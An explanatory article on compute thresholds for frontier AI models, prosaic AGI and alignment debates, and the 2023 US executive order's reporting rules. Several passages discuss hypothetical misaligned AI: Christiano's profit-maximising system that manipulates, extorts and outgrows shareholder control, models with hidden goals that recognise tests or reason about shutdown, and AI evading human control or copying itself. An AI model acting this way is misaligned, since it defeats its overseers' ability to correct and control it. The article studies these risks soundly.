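# Prosaic AGI and frontier models defined by training compute: what the terms mean and how laws use them

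## Frontier models and training compute: the basic terms

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that is among the most capable of its time. The term entered policy debate in 2023, when governments began to consider special duties for the developers of such models and needed to specify which models the duties would cover. Several chose to use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set thresholds of 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) or 10^26 operations.

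Prosaic AGI, a related term from AI safety research, means artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work) built from existing techniques, without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. The two terms are linked by the assumption that known methods keep producing more capable models as developers use more computation. If so, the number of operations used in training roughly indicates which models are the most capable, and perhaps which are the most dangerous. How accurate that is depends on which operations are counted and on how much other factors affect whether a model causes harm.

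### Training and inference

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The output is a probability for every token that could come next. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good worked example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on it, gives numbers that most developers don't publish. The model has 405 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

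In pretraining, the first stage of training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's predicted probabilities with the tokens that follow, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Meta did this with 15.6 trillion tokens. After pretraining, a model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant.

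Post-training supplies that. Meta uses the term for all training outside pretraining. Over several rounds, Meta trained the model on instructions paired with good answers, and on human judgements about which of two answers was better. It also added tool use and did most of the safety work at this stage.

The developer then freezes the parameters, so they stay the same however long a conversation runs. People start using the model in a stage called inference, in which the model takes in a prompt, produces one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

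### Counting the operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second.

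Nobody has to watch the chips to get the count. A standard estimate, which goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, needs only two facts about the model:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the product is added to a running sum. These two operations per parameter make 2N for the whole model. Learning also takes a backward pass, in which the computer calculates how the error would change with each layer's parameters and with that layer's inputs. It uses the first result to adjust the parameters and the second to carry the calculation back to the previous layer. Each of these calculations takes about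 as many operations as the forward pass, so together they add 4N. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, goes through this derivation line by line.

For Llama 3.1 405B the sum is

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

and that is also the figure Meta reports. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, took 3.14 × 10^23 according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), or about 120 times less.

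The formula omits some computation, mainly the part in the model's attention layers that grows with the length of text the model handles at once. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B of 4.06 × 10^25, which differs from the formula's result by about 6 percent. A model trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more would need the detailed calculation.

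In a mixture-of-experts model, a common design, N counts only the parameters that are active for each token. Such a model splits much of its network into blocks, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters in the other blocks do no arithmetic for that token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists an open model named Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25, which is about thirty times too high and would wrongly put the model above a 10^25 threshold.

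Training compute can also be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, the duration of training and the share of the rated speed they actually achieve. Across 23 estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference is tolerable when the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but it could determine whether a model close to a threshold falls above or below it.

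All of this describes pretraining. Erben and colleagues also estimated the compute used for Llama's supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example answers. Their educated guess, as they call it, was about 1 percent of the pretraining figure. People disagree about whether a legal count of training compute should include such later stages. Heim and Koessler would leave them out, partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and would have to keep re-measuring.

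Inference needs no backward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token. A 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B takes roughly 8 × 10^14 FLOP, and about 47 billion such answers would take as much compute as its pretraining run. A popular service can go far past that total, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, without adding to the model's training compute.

### What 10^25 and 10^26 cost

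Converting FLOP to dollars requires assumptions about the chip, the speed it actually reaches and its rental price. In the short post *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed Nvidia H100 chips doing calculations in an 8-bit number format at 40 percent of their rated speed, rented for $2 per chip-hour. Clark then multiplied the total by 1.5 to allow for crashes and bugs in training runs.

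Two of those assumptions now look optimistic. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in a 16-bit format, which halves the rated speed of an H100, and reached about 400 trillion FLOP per second on each chip, or 41 percent of the maximum for that format. Rents have also changed. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that price for actual transactions in mid-October. The right-hand column below shows Clark's figures recalculated with Meta's speed and that rent.

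| | Clark's assumptions | Meta's speed, October 2026 rent |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved speed per H100 | 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s |
| Rent per chip-hour | $2.00 | $2.74 |
| Chip-hours for 10^25 | 3.5 million | 6.9 million |
| Chip-hours for 10^26 | 35 million | 69 million |
| Cost of 10^25, with the 1.5 allowance | $10.4 million | $28.5 million |
| Cost of 10^26, with the 1.5 allowance | $104 million | $285 million |

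The last figure would be $368 million at the median advertised rent of $3.53, which EconoTimes gives alongside the transaction price. Heim and Koessler got lower figures of $7 million and $70 million by making no allowance for failures and using a rent of $1.80, which they described as rather optimistic. So the dollar value of a threshold is uncertain by a factor of three to five, and it changes as chips and rents change. None of these figures covers staff or the experiments before the final run.

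Time is the other constraint. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s at once. At the speed Meta achieved, that cluster would pass 10^25 operations in about 18 days and 10^26 in just under six months if it ran without interruption.

### From compute to abilities, and from abilities to harm

The case for counting operations rests on scaling laws, which are relationships researchers have measured between the resources used in training and the model's prediction error. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next.

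Kaplan and colleagues trained a large set of models, the biggest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss falls as a power of compute. With the best split between model size and data, their fitted exponent was about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, a cut of about 11 percent. Later researchers revised the constants, but the pattern has been reliable enough for companies to use in planning. Before its big training run, Meta trained small models on budgets of between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and extrapolated the results by more than three orders of magnitude. The extrapolation gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens as the best split for the available budget, and Meta built a model very close to that.

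Loss doesn't directly measure the abilities people care about, such as passing an exam or finding a flaw in a program. Meta did forecast a model's score on a science test called ARC Challenge. It first related compute to the probability that a model assigns to correct answers, then related that probability to the share of questions answered correctly. The forecast was only slightly below the big model's actual score. Other abilities have been harder to predict. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, but performance jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least until further scaling reversed the trend.

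Some researchers argue that such jumps come from the way people score the tests. If only an exactly right answer earns a point, a model that is steadily getting closer shows no progress until it gets the answer exactly right. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) partly agree in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, but reply that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as how often a self-driving car crashes. For a regulator, the reply seems right. Even if some smoother quantity was rising all along, it helps only if someone knows to watch it before the jump, and usually nobody does. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute helps to predict average performance over many tasks but is unreliable for any single one.

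The link between abilities and harm is even weaker. A model that finds security flaws helps both people who patch software and people who break into it, and the net effect depends on who has the model, how many of them mean harm and how quickly defenders act. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities and capabilities with risk. Because every link is imperfect, they call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk", although they favour using it. The relationship between compute and capabilities also changes over time, because better methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute.

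### Two meanings of "frontier model"

In ordinary use, "frontier" is a relative word. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the leading AI companies fund, uses it unusually exactly. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, judged by standard benchmarks or by tests for high-risk capabilities. The 12-month lag is meant to include more than the single best model of the day. Even an unchanged model stops being a frontier model once a better one has been in wide use for a year.

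Anderljung and colleagues made danger part of the definition, describing frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Since no one could reliably predict which models those would be, they suggested that regulators begin with models that advance the state of the art. They called the category dynamic and said their definition was too imprecise to use in regulation. People who write about governance still use the relative meaning. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from a China-based international body, defines frontier AI by its capabilities, sets no threshold for parameters or compute, and includes agents and robots built on the leading models.

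A definition like that is hard to use in a statute, because a developer needs to know before training starts whether the law will apply, and can only find out afterwards whether a model is "better than everything a year old". In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested treating any general-purpose model trained with more than some fixed amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", as potentially dangerous. Legislators took up the approach. Compute is now the most common way for laws to define frontier models, according to the US think tank Third Way. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the current thresholds as 10^25 in the EU's AI Act, which doesn't use the word "frontier", and 10^26 in the laws of California and New York.

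A model can be a frontier model in one sense but not the other, as Llama 3.1 405B shows. In July 2024 it was a frontier model in the relative sense, or very near it. In Meta's own tests, it outperformed a January 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark. But its training compute was 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well short of 10^26, so a law with that threshold would not have covered it. By late 2026 many newer models outperform it and no one would place it at the frontier, yet its training compute is still nearly four times the European threshold. A developer who uses 10^26 operations to train on poor data may also end up with a mediocre model that crosses every threshold in force.

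### Filter or final test

A proxy is something people measure because the thing they care about is too hard to measure. Lawmakers care about the risk of serious harm, and they use training compute as a proxy because they can count it in FLOP. How much it matters when a model's compute doesn't match its risk depends on what happens to a model once it crosses the compute threshold.

Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve as a first filter that decides which models get a closer look. They give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. Drink-driving laws, by contrast, commonly use a proxy as the final test, so a driver over the blood-alcohol limit has committed the offence even if they were driving well. Under Heim and Koessler's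 proposal, a developer whose model crossed the compute threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model for dangerous capabilities, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. They allow a few precautions from the start, provided the developer can drop them if the tests show that they were unnecessary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same position and adds that the threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

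The reasoning is that the cruder the measure, the lighter its legal consequences should be, so a count of FLOP can justify some paperwork and testing but could hardly justify a ban. Erben and colleagues go further and would use the number only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, without tying it to any level of danger. This in effect restores the relative meaning of "frontier" and requires someone to keep updating the threshold.

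When the threshold only determines which models get tested, including a harmless model does little damage, since the developer loses just some time and money on tests. Missing a dangerous model is as serious as it would be if the threshold were the final test, because a model below the threshold never gets tested. A lower threshold catches more dangerous models but also sends more harmless ones through the tests. Anderljung and colleagues expected any workable definition to err on the side of including too much.

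## Prosaic AGI: advanced AI built from current methods

Compute thresholds rest on the assumption that known methods keep producing more capable models as developers scale them up. Safety researchers were arguing about this assumption well before legislators took an interest in it. Paul Christiano gave it a name in a November 2016 essay on what he called prosaic AI alignment, which he reposted in 2018, by then working at OpenAI. Christiano uses "alignment" to mean the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want.

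### The definition and two misreadings

Prosaic AGI, as Christiano defined it, can replicate human behaviour but involves no "qualitatively new ideas" about how intelligence works. He thought a large neural network could plausibly match the fast part of human thinking. Engineers could then couple the network to simple mechanisms such as short- and long-term memory and attention, which lets a model pick out the relevant parts of its input. He expected developers to train the result by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's behaviour and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

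Christiano described the process more generally in a 2018 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The designers choose a way of scoring outputs, called an objective, and a very broad class of possible models. A computer then searches that class for a model that scores well, usually by gradient descent, the method of repeated small parameter adjustments that Meta used on Llama. Christiano asked what would follow if this process scaled up to human-level intelligence, and treated the likelihood of that as a separate question.

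The word "prosaic" describes the ideas behind a system and doesn't limit what the system can do, though people sometimes take it to mean weak. Christiano's essay is largely about prosaic AGI that outperforms humans. Prosaic AGI can also use reinforcement learning or memory. Both were in the 2016 sketch, although some people equate the term with pretraining alone.

A weakness of the term is that it covers more each year, as new techniques become existing ones. One forum user has suggested attaching a date, as in "2025 prosaic AI". The natural baseline for judging whether Christiano's scenario has come about is what researchers knew in 2016.

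### Why Christiano would start with this case

Christiano thought prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He put the chance that people would build it at more than 10 percent. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and for 30 years learning algorithms with plenty of computation had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required understanding how to think. The scenario also left the least time to prepare, since prosaic AGI might arrive within 10 to 20 years if it was possible. Christiano guessed that if AI came within 15 years, an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much as it would be if AI came later.

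Christiano also thought nobody would know how to align such a system. His example was an autonomous company trained by reinforcement learning to maximise profit. Profit is easy to measure, so the training could work very well. The company might sell cheaper goods, but it might also manipulate people, extort them or influence government policy. Laws and shareholders could contain it while it was weak. Once it became much more powerful than them, no known method would make it represent the shareholders' interests. People could agree to use only handicapped systems, but each would gain by cheating, and a few cheats with very powerful systems might overtake everyone else. He thought humanity could probably handle this, though with a significant risk of permanent damage.

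Christiano argued against waiting to see what powerful AI looks like before working on alignment. By his definition, building prosaic AGI takes no new ideas about intelligence, so he expected no insight along the way that would make alignment easy. Having the system available might let researchers work several times more efficiently, but it wouldn't give them an approach if they had none. If AGI did need a new idea, he expected it to use many current techniques as well, so some of the earlier alignment work would still apply.

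One commenter disputed Christiano's claim that nobody could use reinforcement learning to implement human wishes. The commenter argued that reward reshapes a system's thinking during training, but the system need not end up wanting reward, so a wise choice of rewards might produce a mind that carries out human wishes. Christiano replied that nobody knew how to choose such rewards, and invited people to propose strategies and argue for them. He agreed that training need not produce a system that tries to get reward, only one that gets a lot of it. This leaves open what the system would pursue in situations unlike its training.

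### How far to follow the likeliest scenario

Researchers in 2016 couldn't know which architecture advanced AI would use. Christiano argued that this uncertainty hurt their alignment work less than it seemed to. If each possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment, and the likeliest design has probability p, then an hour spent on that design has probability p of being useful. Knowing the right design in advance would raise this probability to 1, making the hour at most 1/p times as valuable, or four times if p is 25 percent.

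A commenter thought the formula should use the least likely design. If a research field split its effort among three designs in proportion to their probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the 20 percent design turned out to be the real one, only a fifth of the effort would have been useful. Knowing the design in advance would have made the field five times as productive. Christiano replied that he meant the first extra unit of effort, which a researcher would put into the most likely design. He agreed that an unlucky researcher might have far less impact than one who had known what to work on. The commenter accepted Christiano's reasoning for one person but expected a group to cover several of the more likely designs to reduce its risk.

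They were answering different questions, and both answers are sound. Putting all the effort into the most likely design makes 50 percent of it useful on average. Splitting the effort in proportion to the designs' probabilities makes only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38 percent, useful on average, but some of it is always useful. Splitting also becomes more attractive as returns diminish, since the first hour of work on a neglected design may be worth more than the thousandth on a popular one.

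### Prosaic alignment and its critics

"Prosaic alignment" is research that assumes "prosaic AGI" is the route to advanced AI. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* says such research tends to be concrete and empirical, because researchers can test their proposals on existing systems. Its examples include preference learning and debate. In debate, two AI systems argue over a proposal that a human could not assess alone, and the human judges who won.

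Someone can expect prosaic AGI and still think aligning it is hopeless. The forum question *Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?*, written after GPT-3 appeared, supposes that large companies will simply add computation until they reach AGI, and asks whether aligning the result is almost certainly impossible. Most replies are fairly optimistic. One respondent put the chance that transformative AI would be prosaic at 80 percent.

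The best-known pessimists were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. As Christiano described their view to 80,000 Hours, even a perfect objective would not be enough, because training only checks how a model behaves in the situations that arise during training. Training might produce a system that behaves well in those situations but has a goal very different from human flourishing. MIRI compared this to evolution, which selected humans for having many offspring but gave them a mixture of other drives, and many people now choose to have few children or none. MIRI therefore preferred to study what rational agency is, hoping to find a kind of AI whose reasoning people could understand directly.

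Christiano accepted that the analogy identified a possible problem, but pointed out that evolution involved no attempt to solve it. Human designers can look for situations in which a model would misbehave and train it on them, a technique called adversarial training. They can also aim for a system that helps people keep correcting it, which may be easier than specifying human flourishing exactly. As models become too capable for humans to supervise alone, earlier models could help supervise them. He gave himself a 50 to 60 percent chance of looking clearly right in hindsight and a 10 or 20 percent chance of looking clearly wrong. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), he gave as a general reason for optimism that many algorithmic problems turn out to be either solvable within a century or provably impossible.

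These replies depend on supervisors keeping up with the systems they oversee. In a research agenda for MIRI, Taylor et al. (2016) say that a solution must still work on systems much more capable than today's. However well a method performs now, it fails this requirement if it relies on the system never discovering some fact or never thinking of some strategy. So success on current models is weak evidence about much stronger ones, particularly if the stronger ones can recognise a test or reason about being shut down.

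Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects AI to become more like the brain, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that today's language models are easy to make helpful and honest because they learn mostly by imitating people. He expects future AI to get its behaviour from reinforcement learning instead, and thinks this change will lead it to treat humans as a resource to exploit. Christiano had also assumed that AI would be trained mainly by reinforcement learning, so a shift towards it brings AI closer to the case he was worried about in 2016. It would also make the good behaviour of mostly imitative models a less reliable guide to how future AI will behave.

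### Will known methods go far enough?

The other objection is to the prosaic assumption itself. Christiano's main argument for it in 2018 was that a similar process, evolution, had already produced human intelligence through random variation and the selection of whatever reproduced best. A naive comparison suggested to him that machine-learning experiments about 10^20 times larger than those at the time would certainly produce general intelligence. Better hardware, more spending and methods more efficient than evolution could close much of that gap.

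He considered several objections to this estimate. The natural world might be a richer training environment than any computer could simulate, although he thought most of the relevant complexity came from other organisms, which a simulation would include. Humans might also owe their existence to a freak accident that evolution would rarely repeat. But octopuses became fairly intelligent after their lineage split from ours at some simple worm, so any such accident probably happened very early. A harder problem is that some traits, such as curiosity, may only prove useful over a lifetime. A search that has to simulate many lifetimes to test each variation could need an infeasible amount of computation. This kind of argument shows that enough computation would probably work, but it gives little idea of how much is enough.

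Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes, based on more recent evidence, that the current paradigm will remain dominant for the foreseeable future. In this paradigm, developers scale up computation and data, use learning and search to turn them into capabilities, and improve algorithms to get more from both. The paradigm includes tools and agents.

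DeepMind says this could be wrong if progress stalls or a new paradigm replaces the current one. As evidence against a stall, it cites the growth in training compute for the largest models, which was about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and a study of whether that growth could continue to 2030. The largest training run would then use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 2,000 times the 10^26 threshold. The study found that none of the constraints it examined (power, chips, data and the time signals take to pass through a network) was likely to prevent this. DeepMind's argument against a new paradigm is that no mature alternative shows similar promise, and companies have already invested money and expertise in current methods.

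The second argument shows only that a rival would start at a disadvantage. Byrnes thinks a rival exists, because the human cortex learns in a way that nobody has yet reproduced. He guesses that AI based on the same principles could be trained and run at human level on something like one consumer gaming chip. One reader objected that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing them at one byte each would take thousands of times more memory than a gaming card has. Another reader estimated the brain's computation over a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 and less than a thirtieth of the European threshold. Both estimates are rough, but the second is a reason to doubt that learning human-level ability must take 10^25 operations.

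Byrnes also believes that language models will never reach superintelligence. The abilities of the 2026 models are evidence against that, but they don't show whether there is a route that needs less compute.

### Are the leading systems of 2026 prosaic?

Developers of the leading models in 2026 disclose only part of their training methods. The methods they describe resemble those Meta published for Llama 3.1, with much more reinforcement learning and more computation when the model answers. Most of these techniques are older than Christiano's essay.

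| Ingredient | Known in 2016? | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks trained by gradient descent | Yes, since the 1980s | Networks became vastly larger |
| Transformer, the standard architecture for language models | No, though attention, its central mechanism, was known | Researchers introduced it in 2017 |
| Pretraining on text prediction | Yes, on a small scale | Developers now use trillions of tokens |
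| Reinforcement learning | Yes, for example in the Go program AlphaGo | Developers reward answers that people prefer, or that software can check |
| Extra computation when answering | Yes, AlphaGo searched ahead as it played | Models write out long chains of reasoning |
| Tools and agents | Only in early forms | Models run programs, browse the web and work in teams |

The transformer is the most doubtful entry, because a researcher in 2016 could not have described it. It made training on large amounts of text far more practical, but it involved no new theory of intelligence, and Christiano had already included attention among his simple mechanisms. The leading systems of 2026 are therefore prosaic by his definition. Whether they are AGI depends on how capable a system must be to qualify.

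In the 2018 interview, Christiano proposed a looser test for alignment researchers to use. They can treat the AI as a black box that takes inputs, produces outputs, receives scores and gradually improves. If a new system still fits that description, their methods should work on it, even if its architecture would surprise a researcher from 2018. The 2026 models pass easily, but almost anything that learns would too, so passing doesn't show that AI has gone ten years without a fundamental change.

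A system would differ more clearly from prosaic AGI if people designed it from an explicit theory of reasoning, as MIRI hoped, or if it kept learning in use until people could no longer predict its behaviour from its training. DeepMind considered a version of the second case, in which a model revises its basic concepts while reasoning and its goals drift as a result. In 2025 it judged that models were far from being able to do this and might first need a significantly different architecture.

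A brain-like learner of the kind Byrnes expects might pass the black-box test, since people could still train it by giving it scores. It would still be a radical change for regulators, because it would need so little compute. A system could therefore count as prosaic for alignment research and yet fall below a compute threshold.

### What compute thresholds need from the assumption

The case for using training compute to find dangerous models can be set out as an argument with four premises:

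1. The most capable models come from scaling up broadly known methods.
2. Developers have similar methods at any given time, so the same amount of compute buys roughly the same capability.
3. Most of the computation that produces a capability happens in training, where the law counts it.
4. The most capable models are the likeliest to be capable of serious harm.

If all four hold, the models with the most training compute are the ones to examine first. The first premise is the prosaic assumption, applied to current models instead of AGI. A threshold can work today even if AGI eventually comes from a new idea. It could also fail even if Christiano is right that known methods lead to AGI, because one developer has much better methods or because models gain their abilities from computation the law doesn't count. DeepMind adds that dangerous capabilities could arise from combining components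 that are each easy to reproduce.

Steady efficiency gains are less of a problem for the argument. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, the rate one study cited by DeepMind found for language models up to 2023, then an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 27 months. Models as capable as those a fixed threshold once covered would fall below it. But larger training runs would still tend to produce better models than smaller ones of the same date, provided the improvements spread. Regulators could keep the threshold useful by changing it, although they would have to keep measuring how fast methods improve.

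No new compute threshold would be useful under a new paradigm of the kind Byrnes describes. A single Nvidia A100 running at its rated speed would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 operations. A threshold low enough to cover a model trained on one such chip in a few weeks would also cover a vast number of harmless models. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups worldwide could train such a system, so even a complete register of large data centres would help only slightly.

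A stall in AI progress would disrupt a fixed compute threshold much less than a new paradigm would, since the threshold would only send more and more unremarkable models for testing. DeepMind sees the same difference for its own plans. A stall would make them less relevant but would also reduce the danger they address. The company says a new paradigm would make many of them inappropriate and force it to fundamentally reconsider its approach.

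## The 2023 US executive order: the first 10^26 threshold and the case for using compute

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the development and use of AI. Section 4.2 required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, this was the first compute threshold to take effect. The threshold lasted less than 15 months, but officials had already copied the number into an export rule, and several states later put it into law.

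### What companies had to report

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or public safety. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

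A developer can't check most of that definition before a model exists. The order therefore set numerical thresholds for Commerce to use until it had defined its own technical conditions, which it then had to update regularly. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gives these:

| What had to be reported | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training |
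| A model trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 integer or floating-point operations in training |
| A computing cluster in a single data centre, with networking of over 100 Gbit/s | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI |

A company with a model above the threshold had to report any training under way or planned, and how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers. It had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters) and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully, and what it had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on a few named dangers, such as help with biological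 weapons, the discovery of software flaws and a model's ability to copy itself.

The order did not require companies to run the tests or to get approval before releasing a model. Paul Scharre pointed out in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an annotated copy from the Washington think tank CNAS, that the order did not specify what would happen if officials found a company's safety measures inadequate. Heim and Koessler thought the reporting duty would still push companies to test, since a company with no test results to report would look irresponsible.

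The cluster threshold is easier to understand next to the one for models. Tim Fist, also of CNAS, calculated that 10^20 operations per second took about 50,000 of the best AI chips of the time. Running at 30 percent of their rated speed, which Fist considered typical, they would reach the model threshold in

10^26 ÷ (0.3 × 10^20) ≈ 3.3 × 10^6 seconds

or a little under 40 days. A smaller cluster can train the same model if its owner is willing to wait. This left a hole in another part of section 4.2, which told Commerce to propose rules making US cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers. Until Commerce set its own criteria, a run counted only if it exceeded 10^26 operations and also took place on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. The 16,384 chips Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B had about a third of that capacity, even counting their faster 8-bit speed, and could have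 passed 10^26 operations in just under six months. A foreign developer renting a similar cluster could have trained a model above the threshold without the cloud company having to report it.

### Why 10^26

The order gave no reason for the number. According to CNAS, administration officials said they wanted to cover future systems but not existing ones. Leaked information suggested that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was trained with around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* used the same rumoured figure and called the threshold arbitrary. Anderljung and colleagues offered 10^26 as an example in their white paper earlier that year, but it is unclear whether the drafters took the number from there.

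A fivefold gap closes in about 23 months if the compute used for large models doubles every ten months, as CNAS assumed, or in 14 months at the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler cite. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. Heim and Koessler describe the 10^26 threshold as above the frontier, aimed at models whose abilities nobody has seen yet. It keeps the number of regulated companies small but may miss risky models that already exist.

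People who worked on such rules called the number an imperfect starting point, according to *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in Donald Trump's White House, called the threshold a plausible first draft because the basic aim was to get OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the government about their plans. He expected compute thresholds to fail at anything more ambitious, especially rules that cost developers money.

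Officials seem to have picked a round number somewhat above GPT-4's training compute. They had no published evidence that danger begins there. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that no policy using 10^25 or 10^26 came with a justification for choosing that number over a smaller or larger one. That criticism is fair for the executive order, at least, though it matters less if the threshold only determines who has to file a report.

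### The biological threshold

For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Biological sequences are the strings of letters that describe DNA, RNA and proteins, and a model can learn to predict them much as a language model predicts text. Fist thought a separate threshold made a lot of sense because narrow biological models offered a fairly clear way to cause great harm soon. Fist's example was a study in which researchers used an AI drug-discovery system to design toxic small molecules. But that system learned from chemical structures, not biological sequences, so the biological threshold would not have applied to it however much compute it used.

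Two of the best-known biological models are well above 10^23 FLOP. EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, which designs proteins, in June 2024. Its largest version has 98 billion parameters and a training set of 771 billion unique tokens, so the formula 6ND gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is too low because training used many of the tokens more than once, and D counts every use. EvolutionaryScale reports 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies about 1.8 trillion tokens. The non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, which was trained on DNA, in February 2025. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each one letter of DNA.

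The table adds Evo 2's predecessor and xTrimoPGLM, a protein model that Hooker uses as an example.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Training compute | Multiple of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 | 7 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.13 |
| xTrimoPGLM | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
| ESM3 | 98 billion | about 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 |

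This does not by itself mean that ESM3 and Evo 2 are hazardous. ESM3 is best known for designing a new fluorescent protein, and Evo 2 for predicting which mutations in human genes cause disease. Hooker argues that models above or near the biological threshold don't appear to pose a decidedly different risk from earlier ones, and that officials may have set the threshold too low. The essay gives no test results for this, so it is a reasonable impression rather than a finding.

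A biological model's training data seems to matter more than how long it trained. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model is poor at predicting such sequences. If they had included those genomes in place of an equal amount of other DNA, the model would have been more worrying but would have used the same compute. The weights are also public, so someone else could train the model further on viral genomes with a small fraction of the original compute.

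Some evidence suggests that models below the threshold deserve attention too. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that they had designed complete virus genomes with fine-tuned versions of Evo 1 and Evo 2, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses infect only bacteria. Still, designing a working virus is close to the kind of ability biosecurity officials would want to know about, and training Evo 1 took about an eighth of the compute that would have triggered a report.

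The word "primarily" created another gap. Hooker points out that a developer could keep biological sequences below half of the training data and face only the 10^26 threshold. Galactica-120B, a language model trained on scientific material, can model biological sequences but would probably not have counted as a biological model.

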